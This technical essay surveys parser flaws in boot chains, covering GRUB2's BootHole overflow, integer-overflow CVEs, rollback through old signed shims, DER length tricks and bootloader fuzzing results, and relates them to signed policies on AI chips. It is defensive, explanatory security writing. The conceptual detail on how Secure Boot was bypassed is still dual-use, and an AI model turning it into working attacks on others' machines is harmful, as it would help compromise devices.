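# Parser vulnerabilities in firmware and boot chains, and what they imply for signed policies on AI chips

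## How a boot chain decides what to trust, and where parsers come in

A computer runs several programs before its operating system. They start the processor and memory and find a disk, and each program loads the next. The earliest belong to the *firmware*, the software stored on a device that starts and controls its hardware. The whole sequence, from the first instruction after power-on to the operating system, is the *boot chain*. Anyone who replaces one program in the chain controls everything that loads later, so most modern machines use *secure boot*, in which each program checks the digital signature on the next one before running it. The standard form on PCs is UEFI Secure Boot, named after the Unified Extensible Firmware Interface, the specification that PC firmware follows.

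The programs in a boot chain also read data, including configuration files, pictures, certificates, and the signatures themselves. A *parser* is code that turns these bytes into structured data. Faults in parsers have repeatedly let attackers take over machines whose signature checks were working, through a Linux bootloader's configuration file (BootHole, 2020) and through the logo that a PC shows at start-up (LogoFAIL, 2023). AI accelerators could have the same weakness if they start reading and following *signed policy blobs*, which are digitally signed files of rules.

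### From power-on to the kernel

The US National Security Agency's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) divides the start of a PC into six phases. The firmware first sets up basic hardware resources, then prepares the Secure Boot checks, then starts the drivers for storage, graphics and network. Next, a boot manager picks a disk partition. A bootloader runs from that partition and starts the kernel, the core of the operating system. The first four phases run firmware that comes with the device. The bootloader and kernel are stored on the disk, where an administrator or an attacker with administrator rights can replace them.

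The firmware uses two lists to decide what to run. The allow list, *db*, holds certificates and hashes (short fingerprints computed from files) of acceptable boot programs. The deny list, *dbx*, holds those of programs found to be vulnerable or malicious. The firmware runs a program only if it matches db and does not match dbx. Changing either list requires a Key Exchange Key, and changing those keys requires the Platform Key, which normally belongs to the PC's manufacturer. However, NSA notes that firmware in a fast-boot mode may skip checking drivers that it uses often or that have not changed.

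The rule for programs with more than one signature may also change. Firmware currently refuses a program if any one of its signatures has been revoked, which is awkward now that vendors want to include both a conventional signature and a quantum-resistant one. In *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a white paper for the UEFI Forum, Yao and Brogan (2026) instead propose a fixed order of checks: refuse the program if its hash is in dbx, accept it if its hash is in db, accept it if any one of its signatures is in db and not in dbx, and otherwise refuse it. The Forum has not approved the proposal.

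Most PCs leave the factory with Microsoft's certificates in db, so Microsoft largely decides which boot software PCs trust. According to *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot*, a July 2026 report by the security company ESET, Microsoft signs its own Windows boot programs under one set of certificates and other vendors' boot software under another. This scheme suits Linux poorly because every distribution builds its own bootloader, each build has a different hash, and sending every update to Microsoft would be too slow.

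Linux distributions get around this with *shim*, a small first bootloader that changes rarely. A distribution such as Debian or Red Hat puts its own certificate inside shim and submits the result to Microsoft. Red Hat describes a public security review before Microsoft signs. Since October 2025, Microsoft has required a yearly independent audit from those who submit boot software, and it accepts the shim review board's process as meeting that requirement. At boot, the firmware checks shim against db and dbx. Shim checks GRUB2, the bootloader that most Linux distributions use, against the certificate inside itself. GRUB2 then checks the kernel, which the distribution has signed with the same key. UbuntuHandbook's *Grub boot-loader 2.14 Released with Argon2 & TPM 2.0 Key Protector* (2026) announced GRUB2 version 2.14 in January. Since that version, GRUB2 has checked the kernel through an interface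 that shim provides, where one is available. Shim also keeps its own allow list and deny list, so a machine's owner can add keys without involving Microsoft.

This is a *chain of trust*. Confidence in the kernel depends on GRUB2's check, confidence in GRUB2 depends on shim's check, and so on back to the firmware and the hardware underneath. The firmware's part ends once it has approved the bootloader. If GRUB2 then misbehaves, nothing earlier in the chain will detect it.

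It is easier to sign a flawed component than to revoke it later. *Revocation* means making devices refuse something that was validly signed, and dbx does this mostly file by file, within about 32 kB of storage on a typical PC. The BootHole revocations alone took up about 10 kB. Since version 15.3, shim has therefore also compared version numbers: each component carries a generation number under its signature, and shim refuses any component below a set minimum. Older shims lack this check. ESET found eleven of them, at version 0.9 or earlier, that Microsoft had signed and did not revoke until June 2026. An attacker could install one on any PC that accepted the third-party certificate, whatever operating system it ran. This is *rollback*, installing an older, validly signed version to regain a fixed flaw. The Debian Wiki (2026) gives June 27, 2026 as the expiry date of the certificate behind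 those shims, but expiry has no effect on the Secure Boot check, so firmware continues to accept anything signed with that certificate until dbx forbids it.

### Why a fault in early code costs more

Code that loads earlier generally has more privilege, according to Eclypsium (2020), the firmware security company that found BootHole. It runs before the operating system has isolated programs from one another, and it can alter whatever it loads next, including the kernel and any security software in it. In *SoK*, a survey of 43 bootloaders for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Glosner and Machiry report that most run as one block at the processor's highest privilege level, with no isolation between components.

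The *trusted computing base*, all the code and hardware that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold, is much larger than the signature check. It includes the code that reads file systems, menus and pictures, and most of that code was written without security in mind.

### How a parser goes wrong

In a simple file format, each record might start with a two-byte length, followed by that many bytes of text. Suppose a boot program has reserved a buffer, a fixed stretch of memory, of 256 bytes for the text, and a record has 300 in its length field. If the program copies 300 bytes without comparing the two numbers, the last 44 overwrite whatever memory lies after the buffer, which is called a *buffer overflow*. If that memory holds the address at which the program will continue after the current function, or some other pointer to code, whoever wrote the file may be able to choose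 what the machine runs next.

Now suppose the buffer is big enough and the length field still holds 300, but the file contains only 20 bytes of text. The program reads 280 bytes of unrelated memory and treats them as text. This *out-of-bounds read* may crash the machine, leak a secret, or feed the program data that was never in the file.

An *integer overflow* is harder to spot, because it can occur in code that looks careful. Suppose the programmer now reserves exactly as much memory as each record needs, the declared length plus one byte for an end marker, and stores that sum in 16 bits. The largest number that fits in 16 bits is 65,535, so if a record declares that length, the sum wraps round to zero. The program then reserves no memory for the record but still copies 65,535 bytes. The GRUB2 faults that Eclypsium lists from 2020 include a memory allocator that did not check the requested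 size for such a wrap, and integer overflows in the code that reads symbolic links on two kinds of file system.

The fix each time is to compare the declared length with the space and data actually available, using arithmetic that cannot wrap, before acting on that length. This is easy for one field, but a real parser has many, and omitting the check on one of them can be enough to create a vulnerability.

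### Memory protections, and how far firmware has them

Some of these errors will go uncaught, so operating systems include protections that make them harder to exploit. A *stack canary* is a value placed next to a function's return address; if an overflow has changed the value, the program stops. *No-execute* protection (NX) marks memory that holds data so that the processor will not run it as code. *Address space layout randomization* (ASLR) loads code and data at unpredictable addresses, so that an attacker does not know which addresses to target.

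In 2020 Eclypsium wrote that the UEFI environment had neither ASLR nor NX. That is no longer quite true. Microsoft has since tightened its conditions for signing third-party boot software. Its *UEFI memory mitigations* prohibits program sections that are both writable and executable, and requires sections to line up with memory pages so that the firmware can protect them separately. For Linux, these requirements apply to shim and, as *What is W^X?* (2023) explains, to everything that shim loads, including GRUB2 and the kernel.

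Linux was not ready, and in 2023 kevintremblay's *NX Exception for SHIM Community*, a post on Microsoft's hardware developer blog, announced a limited exception for shims in products already on the market. By 2025 the Linux side had largely caught up, and the Fedora project turned on strict NX checking in its firmware for virtual machines. Fedora then relaxed the check slightly. Its *Improve edk2 security* records a July 2025 update that repairs violations and prints a warning, where the earlier build could crash. GRUB2's own releases gained NX support on EFI platforms in January 2026 with version 2.14, according to UbuntuHandbook.

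The best measurement of which mitigations manufacturers actually ship is *Missing Mitigations* (2025), for which the firmware security company Binarly scanned 5,477 recent firmware images from all the major PC vendors. Stack canaries appeared in 0.12% of the modules. Only 9.38% of the images set a correct NX policy for memory in general. Nearly all the images turned on a narrower protection for the firmware's own modules, but it has no effect on modules that aren't aligned to memory pages, which included 68% of the driver modules Binarly examined. EDK II, the open-source reference code on which vendors build their UEFI firmware, has no ASLR.

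Glosner and Machiry found much the same in a different sample. Of the 43 bootloaders they surveyed, none used ASLR or canaries and nine used NX. The absence of canaries seems somewhat inconsistent with Binarly's account, since the survey includes EDK II and Binarly reports that EDK II enabled canaries for most toolchains in February 2025. Perhaps the survey looked at an older version. The discrepancy matters little for machines in use today, because Binarly expected the change to take months, if not years, to reach products. Even then, some modules may go unchecked. EDK II's documentation describes a version of the stack-canary library that performs no check, for modules that fail with checks inserted, though it advises against using it in most production code.

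Glosner and Machiry point to real obstacles that help explain the lag: the earliest stages run before the hardware that manages memory permissions is active, often at fixed addresses and without a good source of random numbers. But these obstacles can't be the whole explanation, because EDK II sets NX correctly by default for ARM processors and not for x86, and every ARM image in Binarly's collection had it right. Vendors mostly ship the defaults they receive. Eclypsium's old description is therefore still uncomfortably close to the truth for an ordinary x86 PC in 2026.

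### Tags, lengths and values

Every secure boot system has something similar to the length field in the made-up format above. UEFI Secure Boot relies on *X.509 certificates*, signed documents that bind a public key to a name, and on signatures in the PKCS#7 format. Both use *ASN.1*, a notation for describing structured data. Let's Encrypt's *A Warm Welcome to ASN.1 and DER* introduces it for web certificates, which have the same form. Separate rules turn the structure into bytes. The older rules, BER, allow several encodings of the same value. IETF's *Layman's Guide to ASN.1* (2026) presents *DER*, a stricter subset that allows exactly one.

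Every item in DER is a tag, a length and a value. For example, the three bytes 02 01 05, in hexadecimal, encode the integer 5. The tag 02 means an integer, according to the table of common tags that Root supplies with its ASN.1 library. The length 01 means that one byte follows, and the value is 05. Items can contain other items. The bytes 30 03 02 01 05 encode a sequence (tag 30) whose three bytes of content are that same integer. Lengths above 127 need a longer form, set out in *What Is BER (Basic Encoding Rules)*, in which the first byte gives the number of length bytes that follow. A length of 300 is 82 01 2C, where 82 means that two length bytes follow.

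Changing one byte of an encoded value can make a parser read past the end of it. In 02 7F 05, the length field is set to 127 bytes, but only one byte of content follows. A parser that doesn't check the length reads another 126 bytes from the memory that follows. The error is subtler inside a sequence. In 30 03 02 04 05, the inner integer has a stated length of four bytes, but only one byte is left in the sequence. A parser that checks the inner length against the end of the file instead of the end of the sequence may accept it and read into the next item. The longer form of the length field also allows enormous values, so when a parser adds the length to its current position, the result can wrap around to a small number and pass the bounds check.

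A careful parser checks each length against the number of bytes left in the enclosing item, and may support only part of the notation. One helper function in Firefox, visible on Searchfox, handles only items with a one-byte tag and a length from 0 to 127, and returns the value and the rest of the input separately. Firmware that must accept certificates from many vendors usually can't be that strict.

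### Where the input stands in relation to the signature

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes, but not that the program reading them will handle them safely. How much the signature protects a parser depends on whether the parser runs before or after signature verification and on what the signature covers.

*Unsigned input* is data that a boot program reads although no signature covers it. The standard example is GRUB2's configuration file, a text file on the disk that is typically unsigned. An administrator can edit it without invalidating the signatures on shim or GRUB2, so an attacker who can edit it has complete control over what the parser reads. Signing the file would prevent this but make ordinary configuration changes much harder.

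Signing cannot help with *input read before verification*, the data a program must parse to check a signature. A signed file has a *container* (the header, certificates and signature) around a *payload*, the content they protect. The program has to read the container to find the signature, before anything in it has been verified. ESET describes a case in the old shims, now numbered CVE-2026-10797. A signed boot program records the length of its signature in two places. Shim's revocation check used one copy, while its signature check used the other. If the two numbers differed, the revocation check examined the wrong bytes, and a certificate on the deny list could go undetected. The fault affected only revocation by certificate, and only for certificates built into shim; revocation by hash still worked. Shim's developers had fixed it about ten years earlier, but Microsoft's signature on the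 unfixed versions remained valid. The fault arose because two functions read the same file differently, not because of an overflow, so a language that prevents memory errors would not have stopped it.

In another kind of failure, *signed input read wrongly*, the signature is valid but the parser misinterprets or mishandles the content. An attacker without the key cannot write such a file, but may not need to if he can choose from everything the key has ever signed, including old files and files meant for other devices. The failure can also happen without an attacker, since an honest signer can sign a file that crashes the parser. Stronger keys and stricter signature checks do not prevent this failure, because the signature is valid and has already passed the check when the parser starts on the payload.

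## The GRUB2 configuration parser: BootHole, 2020

In 2020, Mickey Shkatov and Jesse Michael of Eclypsium found a way around UEFI Secure Boot on most PCs through GRUB2's configuration file, which typically isn't signed. They called the flaw BootHole (CVE-2020-10713). A very long word in the file made GRUB2 write past the end of a buffer. Whoever wrote the file could then run their own code before the operating system started, even though the signature checks on shim and GRUB2 worked correctly.

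### A configuration file that is also a program

GRUB2 reads its settings from a text file called grub.cfg, commonly found in the EFI System Partition, the part of the disk that holds boot programs. In the sample Eclypsium prints, two `insmod` commands load GRUB2 modules for reading the disk, `search` finds the right partition by its identifier, `linux` specifies the kernel, and `initrd` specifies a small temporary file system that the kernel uses at start-up. The format also has reserved words such as `if`, `while`, `case` and `function`, which are listed in Debian's *yylex.l*, a current copy of the relevant GRUB2 source file. So grub.cfg is a script, and GRUB2 has to contain an interpreter for a small programming language.

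GRUB2's developers generated part of that interpreter with flex and bison, two tools that produce C code from a description of a language. Flex produces the *lexer*, which cuts the text into *tokens* such as words, quoted strings and symbols. Bison produces the code that determines how the tokens fit together. Eclypsium notes that programmers generally consider this better than writing a new parser for every language.

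### The error handler that returned

BootHole is in the lexer. Flex can store the current token either in memory that grows to fit it, which is the default, or in a fixed-size array. GRUB2's source file selects the array. The constant YYLMAX sets the array's size, and because the file doesn't define it, flex's usual value of 8,192 bytes presumably applies.

The lexer measures each token before copying it into the array. If the token has YYLMAX characters or more, the lexer calls an error routine, YY_FATAL_ERROR, to report that the token is too large. The copy comes next and is not in an "else" branch, because Flex's developers assumed that YY_FATAL_ERROR would never return. In an ordinary application, the routine would end the program.

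Flex also lets developers replace YY_FATAL_ERROR with their own version, and GRUB2's developers did so. Jones (2020), in *[SECURITY PATCH 01/28] yylex*, explains that their version printed the message and returned. GRUB2 then went ahead with the copy.

Suppose the limit is 8,192 bytes. A word of 8,191 characters in grub.cfg fills the array exactly, because the copy includes one extra byte to mark the end of the text. If the word has 10,000 characters, the lexer compares its length with the limit and calls YY_FATAL_ERROR, but GRUB2 only prints a line that begins "fatal error" and carries on. The lexer then copies 10,001 bytes into the array, and the last 1,809 overwrite whatever comes next in memory. The copying function takes a maximum length to prevent this, but the lexer passes it the length of the token plus one instead of the size of the array.

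The memory after the array holds more of the lexer's working data. In the copy of flex's code template that the Linux distribution CentOS keeps, the next item is a pointer to the token's text. Eclypsium reported that an attacker could use the overwritten fields to write data anywhere in memory and so take control of the boot, and that the lack of ASLR and NX made this much easier than in a modern operating system. The flaw did not depend on the type of processor, and Eclypsium confirmed it on a signed ARM version of GRUB2 as well.

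INCIBE's *CVE-2020-10713* (2020), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, classifies the flaw as "Buffer Copy without Checking Size of Input". This is somewhat misleading, because the lexer did check the size correctly, but GRUB2 didn't stop when the check failed.

### A safe parser with a condition attached

Eclypsium notes that GRUB2, flex and bison are all complex packages with their own design assumptions. The generated parser was safe only if GRUB2's developers respected an assumption that they had apparently overlooked. Eclypsium says such mismatches between the two sides of a programming interface are a very common source of vulnerabilities.

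The assumption that YY_FATAL_ERROR never returns was easy to miss. Flex's template marks the default error function to tell the compiler that it never returns. But YY_FATAL_ERROR is a macro, a name that the compiler replaces with other code, and a developer who redefines it loses that marker along with the default function. GRUB2's developers had clearly thought about the problem. In a comment above their version, they explained that they had no access to the lexer's internal state and so could do little except print the error. An older copy of the file on Launchpad, which hosts Ubuntu's code, has the same macro in the branch for Ubuntu's 2012 release, so the flaw survived for at least eight years.

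The generated code caught the long token, but the few handwritten lines that handled the error failed, so BootHole is not much of an argument for writing parsers by hand. A test with one word longer than the limit would probably have exposed the mistake, since GRUB2 would have printed "fatal error" and kept running. A reviewer therefore has to read a parser together with the code that handles its errors, even when the parser comes from a trusted tool.

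Jones's two-line repair replaced the printing function with `grub_fatal`, which prints the message and then stops GRUB2, and corrected the comment. Moving the copy into an "else" branch would have fixed only one of the places at risk. Jones lists several other functions in the generated code that rely on YY_FATAL_ERROR never returning, and calls what they do if it returns "wildly unsafe". Making the error routine stop GRUB2 fixed all of them. An attacker who can edit grub.cfg can still prevent the machine from booting, but they could also do that by deleting the file.

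### Would signing the configuration file have helped?

Eclypsium found that all versions of GRUB2 that load commands from an external grub.cfg were vulnerable to BootHole, except one vendor's. That vendor, a maker of bootable tools that Eclypsium does not name, had added code to verify a signature on grub.cfg as well as on GRUB2 itself, so a file edited to exploit the flaw would fail the check.

The vendor had an easier task than a Linux distribution does, because a maker of bootable tools can sign one configuration and ship it to every customer. An ordinary grub.cfg differs from one machine to the next. Eclypsium's sample contains a specific disk's identifier and a kernel version number, which changes with each kernel update. So no distribution could sign all these files centrally. The machine's owner could sign their own file, but if they kept the signing key on the same machine, an attacker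 with administrator rights could use it too.

Signing grub.cfg also leaves the overflow in place and only limits who can supply the long word that triggers it. GRUB2 reads other unsigned data too. It has to read a file system before it can find the configuration file, and two of the other flaws that reviewers found in 2020 were in file-system code.

A configuration file can also do damage when the parser reads it correctly. In May 2020 the researcher Dmytro Oleksiuk disclosed that some HPE ProLiant servers carried a version of GRUB2, signed under an HP certificate, that let the `insmod` command load unsigned code. An attacker could use this command without exploiting an overflow. Either signing the configuration or removing the command would have helped.

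A signed policy for AI chips would probably resemble the tool vendor's file more than an ordinary grub.cfg, since one company would write it for many identical devices. The original form of BootHole, in which anyone with write access to the disk can control the parser's input, should then be fairly easy to avoid. The HPE case would still be relevant, because the damage a policy can do depends on the commands its format includes.

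### From a two-line fix to a coordinated release

Eclypsium approached GRUB2's maintainers in early April 2020, according to the maintainers' account in Linux Today's *An inside look at CVE-2020-10713, a.k.a. the GRUB2 “BootHole”*. An early version of the fix, Jones's *yylex* (2020), is dated April 15 and carries a warning that it was under embargo, meaning that recipients had agreed to keep it secret until a set date. The public release followed on July 29, 105 days after the date on that early version.

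Much of that time went on looking for other flaws because, as Eclypsium explains, replacing bootloaders across the whole industry is very disruptive and nobody wanted to do it again six months later. Security teams at Oracle, Red Hat, Canonical (the company behind Ubuntu), VMware and Debian checked GRUB2 by hand and with static analysis tools, which search source code for likely errors without running it. They fixed dozens of vulnerabilities and dangerous operations that had no CVE numbers at the time. Canonical also found seven vulnerabilities that did receive CVE numbers. Eclypsium gives their severity on the standard ten-point scale, on which BootHole scored 8.2.

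| Number | Fault | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2020-14308 | The memory allocator does not check the requested size, so the arithmetic can wrap | 6.4 |
| CVE-2020-14309 | Integer overflow when reading a symbolic link on a squashfs file system | 5.7 |
| CVE-2020-14310 | Integer overflow when reading a section of a font file as text | 5.7 |
| CVE-2020-14311 | Integer overflow when reading a symbolic link on an ext2 file system | 5.7 |
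| CVE-2020-15705 | GRUB2 loads an unsigned kernel if the firmware starts it directly, without shim | 6.4 |
| CVE-2020-15706 | GRUB2 uses memory it has already freed if a script redefines a function while running it | 6.4 |
| CVE-2020-15707 | Integer overflow when calculating the size of the initrd | 5.7 |

Five of the seven vulnerabilities involve arithmetic that can wrap around. CVE-2020-15705 is a missing kernel check rather than a memory error. CVE-2020-15706, which Ubuntu's *USN-4432-1* (2020) credits to Chris Coulson, could exist only because the configuration language lets scripts define functions. A simpler format, such as a plain list of settings, would not have needed the code that contained this bug.

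Daniel Kiper, a GRUB2 maintainer at Oracle, published the result as a series of 28 patches. He explains in his covering letter, Kiper (2020), in *[SECURITY PATCH 00/28] Multiple GRUB2 vulnerabilities*, that BootHole allows modules to be loaded without a valid signature, which breaks the chain of trust. The patch after Jones's adds arithmetic functions that detect integer overflow, and the next three apply overflow checks to memory allocation throughout the program. The rest mostly fix individual pieces of code, and their range gives a fair idea of how much a bootloader parses, including fonts, menu images, compressed data, JSON and several file systems.

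Besides the GRUB2 fixes, the maintainers needed changes to shim, the Linux kernel, the firmware update tool fwupd and the process for getting vendors' boot software signed. The notice, posted to a public mailing list hosted by Openwall (2020), also lists two kernel vulnerabilities. Linux distributions outside the original group had little time to prepare because their private mailing list received word on July 20, nine days before publication.

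On July 30 Eclypsium added a notice that machines were not restarting properly after installing some distributions' updated packages, and that maintainers recommended holding off on GRUB2 and shim updates until replacements were ready. The notice linked to bug reports at Red Hat, Ubuntu and Debian and to an incident page at Google Cloud. For a short time, installing the fix could disrupt an ordinary user more than leaving the flaw unpatched.

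### The cost of revoking old bootloaders

Even a successful update did not close the hole. An attacker could bring an old, signed, vulnerable copy of GRUB2 to an updated machine and start that instead, according to the public notice quoted in *A long list of GRUB2 secure-boot holes* (Corbet, 2020). Preventing this rollback meant adding the old programs to dbx.

The distributions needed new shims as well as new copies of GRUB2, because an existing shim would still accept every vulnerable build that the distribution had signed. Microsoft therefore prepared dbx entries that blocked the old shims, and Eclypsium counted more than 80 affected. Some manufacturers had signed GRUB2 directly with keys installed at the factory and had to organise their own updates and revocations.

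Windows machines without GRUB2 were vulnerable too. An attacker could copy a signed shim, a vulnerable GRUB2 and a malicious grub.cfg onto a Windows PC and make it boot from them. Microsoft's advisory, as quoted in AUSCERT's *There's a hole in the boot* (2020), limits the problem to systems that trust Microsoft's certificate for third-party boot software and confirms that an attacker could install the affected GRUB2 on them. A PC that trusted only Microsoft's Windows certificate would have refused to run the shim.

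A machine must receive the new shim and GRUB2 before the dbx entries that revoke the old versions, or its operating system will not start. Eclypsium describes several ways an organisation can still run into this problem after updating its main systems carefully. A computer with two operating systems may have had only one of them updated. Recovery discs made before July 2020 stop working on machines that have the new dbx. A replacement computer of the same model may arrive with the new dbx already installed and fail to start from the organisation's existing disks.

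A much smaller revocation had failed earlier that year. The security company Kaspersky distributed a free Rescue Disk for cleaning infected computers that would not start. A researcher showed in April 2019 that its bootloader, a version of GRUB2, could run untrusted boot software, and Kaspersky's *FAQ* dates the repaired version to August 2019. In February 2020 Microsoft released an update that added the old bootloader to dbx. Machines from several manufacturers ran into errors, and according to Eclypsium some became unusable. Microsoft withdrew the update. Its *Security update for Windows 10* (2020) attributes this to a problem on "a sub-set of devices" and says the same update will not be offered again. A later dbx update replaced it.

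That attempt concerned one company's rescue tool. With BootHole, Microsoft had to block bootloaders from practically every Linux distribution, so it understandably released the new dbx entries at first only for people who chose to install them by hand. As a result, any machine whose owner did nothing would keep accepting the old shims. The entries also took up much of the limited space in dbx, which is partly why shim now compares generation numbers.

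### Does it matter if the attacker is already an administrator?

The usual objection to treating BootHole as serious is that the attacker must already have extensive access. According to the official description, reproduced in Launchpad's *CVE 2020-10713*, the attacker needs physical access to the machine, control of a network from which it boots, or remote access with root privileges, the Linux equivalent of administrator rights. An intruder with root privileges can already read the owner's files, install programs and delete backups. AUSCERT, an Australian computer emergency response team, advised organisations to consider this requirement when assessing their own risk. Eclypsium, which sells products that monitor firmware and bootloaders, had some commercial interest in BootHole being treated as serious.

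The objection is weaker than it seems because, as Eclypsium points out, Secure Boot was explicitly designed to keep unauthorised code out of the boot chain even when that code runs with administrator rights. Controlling the bootloader also lets an intruder do things he could not do before, such as alter the kernel before any security software loads and remain on the machine while the operating system appears normal. And two of the three routes don't require an administrator's password. Someone who has a few minutes alone with a laptop, or who controls a company's network boot server, may have no account on the machine.

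BootHole's severity score of 8.2 already accounts for the high privileges an attacker needs. That requirement lowers the score, but the score also rises because the damage extends beyond GRUB2 to everything that loads afterwards. If the effects had stayed within GRUB2, the same formula would have given 6.7.

The force of this objection depends on whom the device must resist. The owner of a home PC is usually also its administrator, and Secure Boot protects that person from intruders who already control most of the system. An AI chip with a signed policy limiting what its operator can do would instead have to resist its own administrator. The operator would have administrator rights and physical access from the first day, so an attack that required both would be an ordinary threat.

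For PCs, the objection is more persuasive as an argument about when to revoke. An attacker can use BootHole only after getting into a machine, whereas a faulty dbx update can disable thousands of machines without an attack. Eclypsium's advice reflected this difference. It told organisations to start monitoring their boot partitions immediately and to keep installing operating-system updates, to make it harder for attackers to gain administrator rights. They should then test the revocation on the PC models they used and extend it to a few machines at a time.

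## Bootloaders since BootHole: surveys, fuzzing and AI-assisted review

BootHole came from an unusual mistake in which an error routine returned when it should have stopped GRUB2. Researchers have since examined bootloaders much more closely and found many more errors in code that reads untrusted data. Most were in code that reads file systems, pictures, network traffic and executable files, and few were in code that reads configuration files.

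### The causes of 85 earlier flaws

The fullest survey of past flaws is in *A Comprehensive Memory Safety Analysis of Bootloaders*, a 2025 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium paper by Wang, Wang and colleagues. They searched the CVE database, the public register of vulnerabilities, and worked out the cause of each bootloader flaw they found. The 85 flaws were in Das U-Boot (34), GRUB2 (33), shim (13) and barebox (5). Manufacturers mostly use U-Boot and barebox in embedded devices.

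The researchers sorted the flaws by where an attacker's data would enter. Storage devices accounted for 41, network traffic for 24, and commands typed at a console for 12. The other eight included four in code that processes settings stored in the firmware's own memory and two comparisons whose timing could leak a secret.

Code for reading executable files had 15 flaws, and so did code for NFS, a protocol for fetching files over a network. Code for file systems had 11, for fonts five and for images three. Configuration-file parsing, the category that includes BootHole, accounted for only four.

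Bootloaders contain many parsers because they can't rely on an operating system. To read one file, a bootloader needs its own disk driver, code for partitions and file systems, and a parser for the file. GRUB2 supports more than 20 file systems. An attacker can choose any file system built into a given copy, for instance by plugging in a USB stick formatted with an obscure one.

Almost all of this is unsigned input. Signing more files would help with some of it, such as fonts, but not with the file systems that hold them.

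### Fuzzing nine bootloaders

Wang and colleagues then looked for new flaws in nine open-source bootloaders by *fuzzing*, or running a program on large numbers of altered inputs and watching for failures. Bootloaders are hard to fuzz because standard tools need an operating system underneath, and a bootloader that writes to the wrong memory may keep running instead of crashing. An earlier researcher had compiled U-Boot as an ordinary application to get around this, but the crashes he found did not occur in the real bootloader.

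The new framework runs each bootloader in a virtual machine. Once the bootloader has initialized, added test code makes it read outside data, for example by mounting a file system and opening the files on it. When the bootloader requests data from the disk or network card, the framework supplies altered data instead. For pictures and other single files, the framework calls the parser directly. A tracing feature in Intel processors records which code ran, and the framework uses this record to choose further inputs. To catch overflows that cause no crash, the framework adds eight bytes with a known value after each block of memory the bootloader reserves, and reports an error if the value changes.

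The researchers first tested the framework on seven known vulnerabilities. It reproduced all seven, although for one they had to supply a disk partition with a special name. They then ran it for three weeks on three servers and found 39 vulnerabilities, 38 of them new.

| Bootloader | File systems | Other files | Network | Console | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRUB2 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 14 |
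| rEFInd | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| barebox | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Limine | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Das U-Boot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Easyboot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| CloverBootloader | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| shim | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| systemd-boot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All nine | 19 | 12 | 5 | 3 | 39 |

In a typical flaw, CloverBootloader's picture reader takes a picture's width from the file, subtracts two, and uses the result as the limit of a loop. If the width is one, the subtraction wraps around to about 4.3 billion, and the loop writes far past the end of its buffer. Easyboot divides by a number read from the disk without checking that it isn't zero.

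Wang and colleagues write that some of the GRUB2 flaws could lead to a Secure Boot bypass "if properly exploited", but they do not say how many of the 39 flaws an attacker could use, and they describe no working attack. Nine of the 39 are divisions by zero and three are null-pointer dereferences, which would normally only stop the machine. The 19 heap overflows are more worrying. Developers had confirmed or patched 29 of the flaws by the time of the paper, and five had CVE numbers.

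The age of the GRUB2 code is also slightly unclear. The researchers say they chose the latest version of each bootloader and date GRUB2's last update to May 2024, but they label it 2.02-beta2, an old version number. However, GRUB2's developers confirmed all 14 flaws.

For comparison, the researchers ran two popular static analysis tools on the same nine programs. Three of CodeQL's 105 warnings were real, as were four of the Clang Static Analyzer's 151. The fuzzer produced 43 reports, of which 39 were real and four came from mistakes in the researchers' test code. But CodeQL found two flaws in U-Boot that the fuzzer missed. One was an out-of-bounds read, which the fuzzer could not detect because it caused no crash.

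### How well do existing tools work?

Glosner and Machiry reached a gloomier view of automated testing in their 2026 survey. Their 43 bootloaders include firmware such as EDK II, operating-system bootloaders such as GRUB2, and single programs such as U-Boot that do both jobs. Across these they define six attack surfaces:

- invasive hardware access, such as disturbing a chip's clock signal
- external hardware, such as a malicious USB device
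- remote access through network boot
- stored data that an attacker can change, which covers BootHole
- features that remain callable after the operating system has started
- features available during boot, such as a command shell

They collected 25 tools for finding vulnerabilities, mostly from a decade of leading security and software-engineering conferences. Many were unavailable, needed special hardware or would not run, which left seven to test. They ran these on old revisions of seven bootloaders, one revision each, chosen to include as many known flaws as possible. The seven revisions had 90 known flaws in total.

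The seven tools found few of the flaws. STASE, which combines static analysis with symbolic execution (working through a program's possible paths mathematically), found five of the 16 in EDK II. Glosner and Machiry's own fuzzer, FuzzUEr, found one, and the other five found none. CodeQL was the only tool that ran on GRUB2, where it missed all 29 known flaws and raised 17 false alarms.

This result reflects the usability of published tools more than the limits of fuzzing. Glosner and Machiry left out Wang's fuzzer, the one most relevant to GRUB2, because they found its documentation inadequate, and they ran CodeQL without special configuration. Still, bootloader maintainers have the same tools to choose from. Of the open-source bootloaders in the survey, only EDK II and systemd-boot use OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects, and it reaches less than 30% of the code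 in each.

### Microsoft's review with Security Copilot

In March 2025 Microsoft published 20 vulnerabilities its researchers had found in GRUB2, U-Boot and barebox, partly with Security Copilot, its AI assistant for security work. The team also used fuzzing, CodeQL and manual review.

The researchers first asked Copilot which parts of a bootloader were most likely to contain vulnerabilities. It listed networking, file systems and cryptographic signatures. They were already studying the network code, and the firmware handles most of the cryptography, so they chose file systems. They gave Copilot GRUB2's code for JFFS2, a file system for flash memory, and asked for its security problems, then for the five most pressing. They checked all five by hand. Three were false positives, one was real but not exploitable, and one was an exploitable integer overflow.

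The team then had Copilot search for the same pattern in other GRUB2 files, and reviewed the code themselves in case it had missed any. They suspected that other projects had copied GRUB2's file-system code, so they asked Copilot to find similar code on GitHub. The first results were mostly copies of GRUB2 itself, but after more searching and manual review they found similar code in U-Boot and barebox.

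| Bootloader | File-system code at fault |
|---|---|
| GRUB2 | UFS, SquashFS, ReiserFS, JFS, RomFS, UDF, HFS (two flaws) |
| Das U-Boot | SquashFS (three flaws), EROFS |
| barebox | SquashFS, ext4, CramFS, JFFS2, persistent storage |

GRUB2's three remaining flaws were in two commands and in a comparison whose timing could leak information.

Microsoft's example is GRUB2's JFS code for symbolic links, which are files that contain the path of another file. The code adds one to a path length read from the disk without checking for integer overflow. The result can wrap to zero, in which case GRUB2 allocates no memory but still copies the path.

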